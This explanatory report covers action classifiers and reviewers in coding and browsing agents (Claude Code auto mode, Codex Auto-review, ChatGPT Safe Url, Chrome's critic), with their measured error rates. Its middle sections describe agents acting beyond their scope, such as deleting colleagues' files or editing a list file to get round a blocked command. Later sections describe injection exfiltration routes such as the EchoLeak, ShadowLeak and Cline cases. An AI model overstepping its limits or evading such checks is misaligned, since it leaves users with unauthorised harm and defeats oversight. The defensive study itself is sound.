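The classifier is a full language model with written instructions, unlike the small detectors that score text. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, and chooses to block if the answer is unclear. If the first decision is to block, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one rarely runs.

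The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging. They also require the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise the fix. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

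### Why the classifier doesn't receive tool results

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes tool results, since an injection in one of them could fool the classifier as well as the agent. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier receives the tool call to upload passwords to an outside address, but not the file. It can still block the upload because the user never asked for it.

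The program also removes the agent's explanations, so a manipulated agent can't argue for its action. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

Hiding tool results from the classifier also hides where the agent got its information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up. The problem would be worse for an invoice-paying assistant with the same design, whose classifier would receive a payment and an account number but not the email the number came from.

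This design also gives a lot of weight to whatever is in the user's message. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's input. Since the spring, Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. It covers sending code or secrets to outsiders.

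When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent treats the request as if it came from its user. This is how injections got past CaMeL when it protected each agent separately. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the original user's request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work, and adds a warning to the result if something looks wrong.

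### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

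The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 independent actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm, rather than abandon the whole task.

The 17% is less certain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so harmful actions nobody noticed are missing.

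In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Monitors in experiments also have trouble distinguishing actions related to a request from actions the user authorised. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

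By November, Anthropic's documentation said that a user's approval had to name both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. Users can also set limits, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation before each decision, so a limit can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. A fixed rule in the settings isn't lost this way.

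### A reviewer that reads more

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that a second agent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals.

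On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injection-caused actions that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues thought many of those misses were too minor to block. Their red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, also misled the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved. OpenAI itself uses Auto-review with a sandbox and a restricted network.

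Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives shortened tool results, and it can look things up with commands that change nothing.

### Requests that don't state their limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with 128 requests to delete old files and code branches, cancel jobs or restart services. The requests didn't make their limits clear, and each involved some off-limits targets, such as a job that belonged to a colleague. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them would have affected an off-limits target. Its auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81%.

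Nearly half of those misses never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it sometimes edited the file that listed them. Auto mode treated the edit as routine because the file was in the project folder. The reasoning behind the second tier doesn't hold in these cases, because a file edit can have an immediate effect outside the code. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

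The classifier was stricter where mistakes would be more serious. In the high-risk environments, which included production systems, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of safe actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Decision theory recommends being stricter when the stakes are higher, but this doesn't help the classifier distinguish a user's own job from a colleague's.

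In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 requests to test Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files from several projects without saying whose files it could delete. Nothing in that request or the tool results would have shown that a colleague's files were off limits, although a cautious checker could have asked the user.

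Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing a threshold can't achieve. The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. Three runs on the original requests missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, but the improvement is much larger than that variation. However, Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the results show what a complete and correct statement can do, and a user's own statement might leave something out.

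When the agents themselves received the clearer requests, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

In another test, Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same actions with different amounts of context. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 62% with them. With the limits stated, they missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them. Tool results can show who owns job abc123, but this helps only if the checker knows that ownership matters. The tool results contained no injections, so the test measures the benefit of showing them to a checker but not the risk that led Anthropic to hide them.

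Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised because the harm seemed small or reversible. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, but blocked all 46 it rated as poorly authorised and high risk. A reviewer that considers the stakes can therefore override a limit the user has set, unless its instructions forbid that.

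### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people who face constant permission prompts don't review them carefully. It doesn't claim that auto mode is better than careful human review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands.

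A study with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

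| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after at least fifty prompts.

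The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and each decided about only one dangerous command. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier with a list of dangerous actions is better suited to those than to ambiguous requests. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, and a checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% from March suggests that auto mode doesn't simply block everything, but it comes from different data. Still, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain, and the decline over a session is consistent with people tiring of repeated prompts.

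In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. He points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists injections.

### More context about the destination

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which changed the classifier and sent it back for another test. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

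Anthropic's main change was to give the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings. Before the agent uploads code, the program checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the program checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic also added rules about where the agent may send sensitive data.

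The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier missed 12% of that set too, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms in this test.

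This is some of the most direct evidence from a product that context about the action improves a check. The program looks up the added facts itself, whereas a tool result may contain text from an attacker. A developer can therefore give a checker more context without giving it everything the agent has read.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a working company's database.

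Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random. People with riskier projects may have kept manual approval because they wanted more control, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged trivial cases more often in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show alone that auto mode caused the difference.

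### Seventy-two injection scenarios

Unlike those two comparisons, a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, focused on injections. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

| Agent | Without action review | With action review |
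|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero applies separately to Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. This is good evidence that reviewing actions can help an agent that does follow injections.

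The test shows much less about how well auto mode stops attacks. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance. Yang and colleagues had a similar result with 244 injection cases from AgentDojo, where none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action for a checker to block.

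Zero successes also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attack works in a share *p* of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in 72 independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)⁷². This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4%, so the data can't rule out rates up to about 4%. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.4%, but ten runs of one scenario use the same attack and will often end the same way.

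These limits apply only to attacks of the same kind. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't adapt them to the models in the test. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

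According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. This suggests that auto mode stopped some attacks in those scenarios. In a broader test of Opus 5 by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%.

Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell developers to download model files with a certain command before running the tests. The command is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach, but to a checker it looks like an ordinary step in running the tests, as the user asked. Later in August, a security researcher reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

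### ChatGPT and the web address as a leak

OpenAI puts less emphasis on recognising attacks in ChatGPT. In its March 2026 account, it says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects the worker to believe some customers who lie, so it sets a limit on refunds that works whether or not anyone spots the lie.

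OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, such as a web page that a stranger can edit, and a sink, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so the developer can put the safeguard at the sink. In most of the attacks OpenAI has observed on ChatGPT, the attacker tries to make it send a secret from the conversation to an outsider. The model usually refuses, and Safe Url, a safeguard on the links the agent opens, covers the cases where it doesn't.

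An injection can make an agent send private data to a site's owner inside a web address. The user may notice nothing, since an agent can make such a request just by loading an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works:

1. A separate program explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations.
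2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
4. If it isn't there, ChatGPT tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

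OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. It also worried that a strict list would cause so many warnings that people would stop reading them. OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to sites that have asked it not to catalogue them.

Safe Url bases its decision on the action, not on anyone's intentions. It ignores how persuasive the web page was and what the user asked for, so the wording of an injection can't change its decision. However, it covers only one sink, and it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or prevent a false summary. In principle, an attacker could also publish a thousand pages in advance and have the agent open the one whose number matches a secret, which would leak about ten bits even though every address is on record. OpenAI's two posts explain the design but don't measure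 how many leaks Safe Url stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing.

Agents still need training against injection even when their possible actions are limited. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack the Atlas browser agent. The attacker can test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, study its reasoning and revise the text before using it. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, but said that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

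It also advised users to give narrow instructions instead of asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. Narrow instructions give an attacker less room to manipulate the agent. The results from Yang and colleagues support the advice for a different reason, which is that narrow instructions give a checker something definite to enforce.

### Chrome's separate critic

Google's design for agents in Chrome uses almost every method discussed so far. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a main model that reads web pages and plans the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal.

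The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Google thus made the same choice as Anthropic, for the same reason. If the critic rejects an action, the main model receives feedback and can plan again.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and a shorter list of sites where it may also click and type. A component that doesn't read web content adds a site only if the task needs it. If the agent is collecting ingredients from a recipe site and filling a basket at a grocery site, the user's bank would be on neither list, so an injection in a recipe couldn't make the agent use the bank account. At launch, Google had built only a simpler version that tracks the sites where the agent can both read and act. Like ChatGPT, Chrome allows an address written by the model only if that address is already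 known to be public.

A text classifier checks each page for injections while the main model is working, and it can stop actions based on a page it flags. Parker presents the classifier as one layer among several because it can't flag every malicious text.

Chrome relies on the user for the most serious actions. The agent asks before opening a banking or medical site or signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message so the user can approve or complete the step. Parker gives no success rates for any of these layers, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes.

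If the user had asked for a payment, the critic could approve one to a false account, because it can't read the page that supplied the account number. The user would then have to notice the mistake. The tester study gives little reason to expect this, but its testers faced a long series of similar prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may therefore give more attention to a request that covers a whole plan, or to one that appears only before a payment.

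## Reported incidents and the permissions they depended on

Incident reports describe the permissions that prompt injections relied on outside benchmarks. In three of the best-documented cases, security researchers demonstrated attacks on accounts and data they had set up themselves. A fourth case was a real attack on the coding tool Cline.

### Four cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, an outsider only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and include an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried internal data to the attacker.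 Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call this the first real-world attack of its kind, by which they mean an attack on a product in actual use. Microsoft fixed the flaw by May 2025 and said no customers were affected.

The second case involves GitHub, where developers keep software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test of GitHub's official connector, which lets an AI agent work through a user's account. The researchers planted an issue in a public repository and asked Claude Opus 4 to look at its open issues. The agent read the account's private repositories and published information from them in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The leak included the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

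The planted email that worked in half of OpenAI's tests came from the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack's target, Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. With Gmail connected, the agent copied an employee's name and address from the inbox into a URL and opened it. Radware reports success in 100% of its repeated tests. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because Radware used several versions of the email and neither company says how many trials it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it.

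In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent to sort issues on their GitHub project. The agent could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could write text for it to read. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found that an injection through this agent could lead to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. He reported this on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, somebody used the still-valid credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the assistant that Zhao and colleagues attacked in their live test.

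Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours and that the rest of the program was unchanged. The grith.ai blog, in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counts about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be smaller because one machine can download a package several times. The attacker probably started with an injection. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release process from the days around 1 February and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says the starting point is unclear.

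| Case | Source of influence | Private data within reach | Way out | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | An email from any sender | Mail, files and chats that Copilot retrieved | An image in the answer | Data leaked in tests |
| GitHub connector (demonstration) | An issue in a public repository | All the user's private repositories | A public pull request | Personal details leaked from a test account |
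| Planted email (demonstration) | An email from any sender | The Gmail inbox | A web address the agent opened | A name and address leaked in tests |
| Cline (real attack) | Probably a GitHub issue | Publishing credentials | Shell commands with internet access | An unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads |

### Checking the text

Microsoft already screened incoming text with a classifier, but it missed the EchoLeak email. A screen that used only the text could have detected that a message from outside the company contained instructions, but that is true of many business emails. The email to Deep Research contained an unfamiliar web address, as most newsletters do.

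Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors also missed its planted issue. Even a detector that flagged the issue couldn't have determined that this agent had access to the user's private repositories.

The Cline incident might have been the easiest for a manipulation screen to catch, because a bug report's title has little reason to contain instructions for the reader. But the title didn't need to contain any harmful code, so the screen would have had to flag the instruction itself.

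These cases are a biased sample for judging text screens. Attacks that a screen catches rarely become public, so the reported incidents are mostly the screens' failures. EchoLeak is evidence that skilled researchers could write one email that Microsoft's classifier missed, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary attacks the classifier stops.

### Checking the pending action

The GitHub case is the easiest for a check on actions to catch. The user asked about issues in one public repository, and the agent then tried to read a private one. A monitor could have flagged the mismatch before anything leaked. Claude Desktop, the program used in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

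Invariant Labs proposes a rule in ordinary code that limits the agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository in the pending call with the one the agent used before, and blocks the call if they differ. It doesn't have to interpret any text, but it also blocks legitimate work that involves two repositories. GitHub (2025) later added a check that searches tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and similar secrets. This check would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because it doesn't look for information such as salaries.

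In the Deep Research test, the agent was about to open a web page. Radware recommends checking whether an agent's actions remain consistent with the user's goals, but that might not flag this visit, because the user had made the broad request to check "every source which could supply information" about a new employee process. Safe Url is more useful here because it checks whether the address is publicly known, regardless of how well the visit fits the request.

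In the Cline incident, a monitor would have received a shell command from an agent whose job was to sort bug reports. In Khan's tests, the command installed a software package. A strict monitor could have blocked it as unnecessary for the task, but nothing in the command showed that the package's code could reach Cline's release process.

In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's browser displayed the answer. No tool call was harmful, so a monitor that examined only tool calls would have had nothing to block. To catch the leak, a developer would have had to treat displaying an answer as an action and check every image in it.

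### Listed and effective permissions

An agent's listed permissions are the ones in its settings and tool descriptions. Its effective permissions are everything it can actually cause, including through other programs that process its output. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a tool can pass stolen data to an attacker by loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

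Copilot's listed permissions were to search company data and answer employees. It could also send data out, because browsers load images automatically. Ravia says the researchers know of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

The GitHub connector had broad permissions because it worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The user asked about one repository, but the agent could read all the repositories in the account.

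Cline had the widest gap between what its agent was permitted to do and what a hijacked agent could do. Its issue-sorting agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, all of the project's automated jobs on GitHub shared a cache, which stores files to save time when building software. The nightly release job held the publishing credentials and ran files from this cache, so a hijacked agent could leave a file there and wait for the job to run it. The credentials for nightly test versions could also publish regular ones, which meant the agent could change what Cline's users installed.

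Cline made a similar mistake when it tried to revoke the credentials. Its developers looked at a management page that listed no active credentials, although one still worked. They now test whether revoked credentials still work.

| Case | Listed permissions | Effective permissions | Removing this would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Search company data, answer employees | Send that data to an outside server | Automatic loading of images in answers |
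| GitHub connector | Use GitHub for the user | Copy private files to a public page | Access to private repositories |
| Planted email | Read Gmail, browse the web | Send parts of the inbox to any server | Opening addresses that aren't publicly known |
| Cline | Read code, write to issues | Run code in the release process | Shell commands |

The table names a permission that the task could do without, though in most of these cases the developer could have removed a different one. An agent doesn't need a shell to sort bug reports, and Khan recommends letting such an agent only read files and run a few necessary GitHub commands. Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, which protects its releases even if an attacker hijacks another job. Deep Research can't work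 without web access, so a developer has to restrict which addresses it opens.

Blocking automatic image loading would have been a less complete remedy for EchoLeak. The attacker could still have tried to get Copilot to display a link, but the employee would have had to click it.

Security researchers already take permissions into account when they rate flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on a flaw that let other browser extensions take control of Claude for Chrome and read the user's mail. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode. The attack used a forged click instead of planted text, but it also does more harm when the agent can act without the user's approval.

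### Two rules of thumb

Willison advises people who connect their own tools to an agent never to combine the three parts of the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out). A company can fix a leak in its own product but can't control which other tools a user adds. A single connector can also provide all three parts, and Willison gives GitHub's as an example.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

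- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer could accept mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run the assistant without real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message (limiting C). An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

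The main difference is that Meta's rule also covers harmful actions other than leaks, such as a payment to a thief.

Both rules would have flagged the GitHub connector and Deep Research, whose listed permissions already included all three properties. For the other two agents, the result depends on which permissions the developer counts. By their listed permissions, Copilot had A and B, and Cline's issue-sorting agent had A and C but not B, because Cline's code is public and the agent's access to GitHub was narrow. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But both agents had all three properties if images and the shared cache are counted, so the rules' reliability depends on how well the developer knows what the agent can reach.

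The rules also flag many agents that people want. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, knows the user's calendar and sends replies has all three properties even if nobody attacks it. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve anything. Approval may be a weak safeguard even with a person present, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

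An agent with only two of the properties in Meta's rule can still cause harm, such as by giving a false summary. Meta doesn't count misinformation in an agent's answer among the serious outcomes the rule addresses.

### What case reports leave out

A case report can show that an attack is possible, but we can't estimate from four cases how often such attacks happen. Researchers choose which products to test and are more likely to publish attacks that work. Counting reports in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, doesn't solve this because it includes demonstrations, such as the one in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), as well as attacks like the one on Cline. Severity scores don't measure frequency either. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), although there was no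 evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

In 2026, Google searched for planted instructions in a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many matches were false positives, such as research papers, educational posts and security articles about injection. A few pages tried to make an agent send out private data, but Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The search covered static websites but not social media, and it couldn't have found attacks sent by email, as in two of the four cases.

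Attackers' aims may also be changing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. These pages are evidence of attempts, but they don't establish that any agent has paid.

The people who plant instructions aren't always criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a site's owners and contributors can do it too. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions for his AI agent to provide his login name, his public internet address and the agent's own instructions, among other things. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a measure against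 automated abuse and said it would stop. A system that trusted all text from the user's own cloud provider would have trusted these instructions too.

There is no sign that any agent sent Alibaba the data. The developer noticed the instructions because his ordinary requests had started to fail. If an agent ignores an injection and finishes its task, as OpenAI says ChatGPT usually does, the user may never learn of the attempt. Public cases therefore leave out many failed attacks.

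The reported incidents may also leave out successful attacks. Radware's attack ran on OpenAI's servers and displayed nothing, so neither the user nor an employer monitoring its own network would have seen the data leave. The attacker who used Cline's credentials published a changed package where anyone could inspect it, and Cline replaced it the same day. Attacks with visible effects are probably overrepresented among the known cases.
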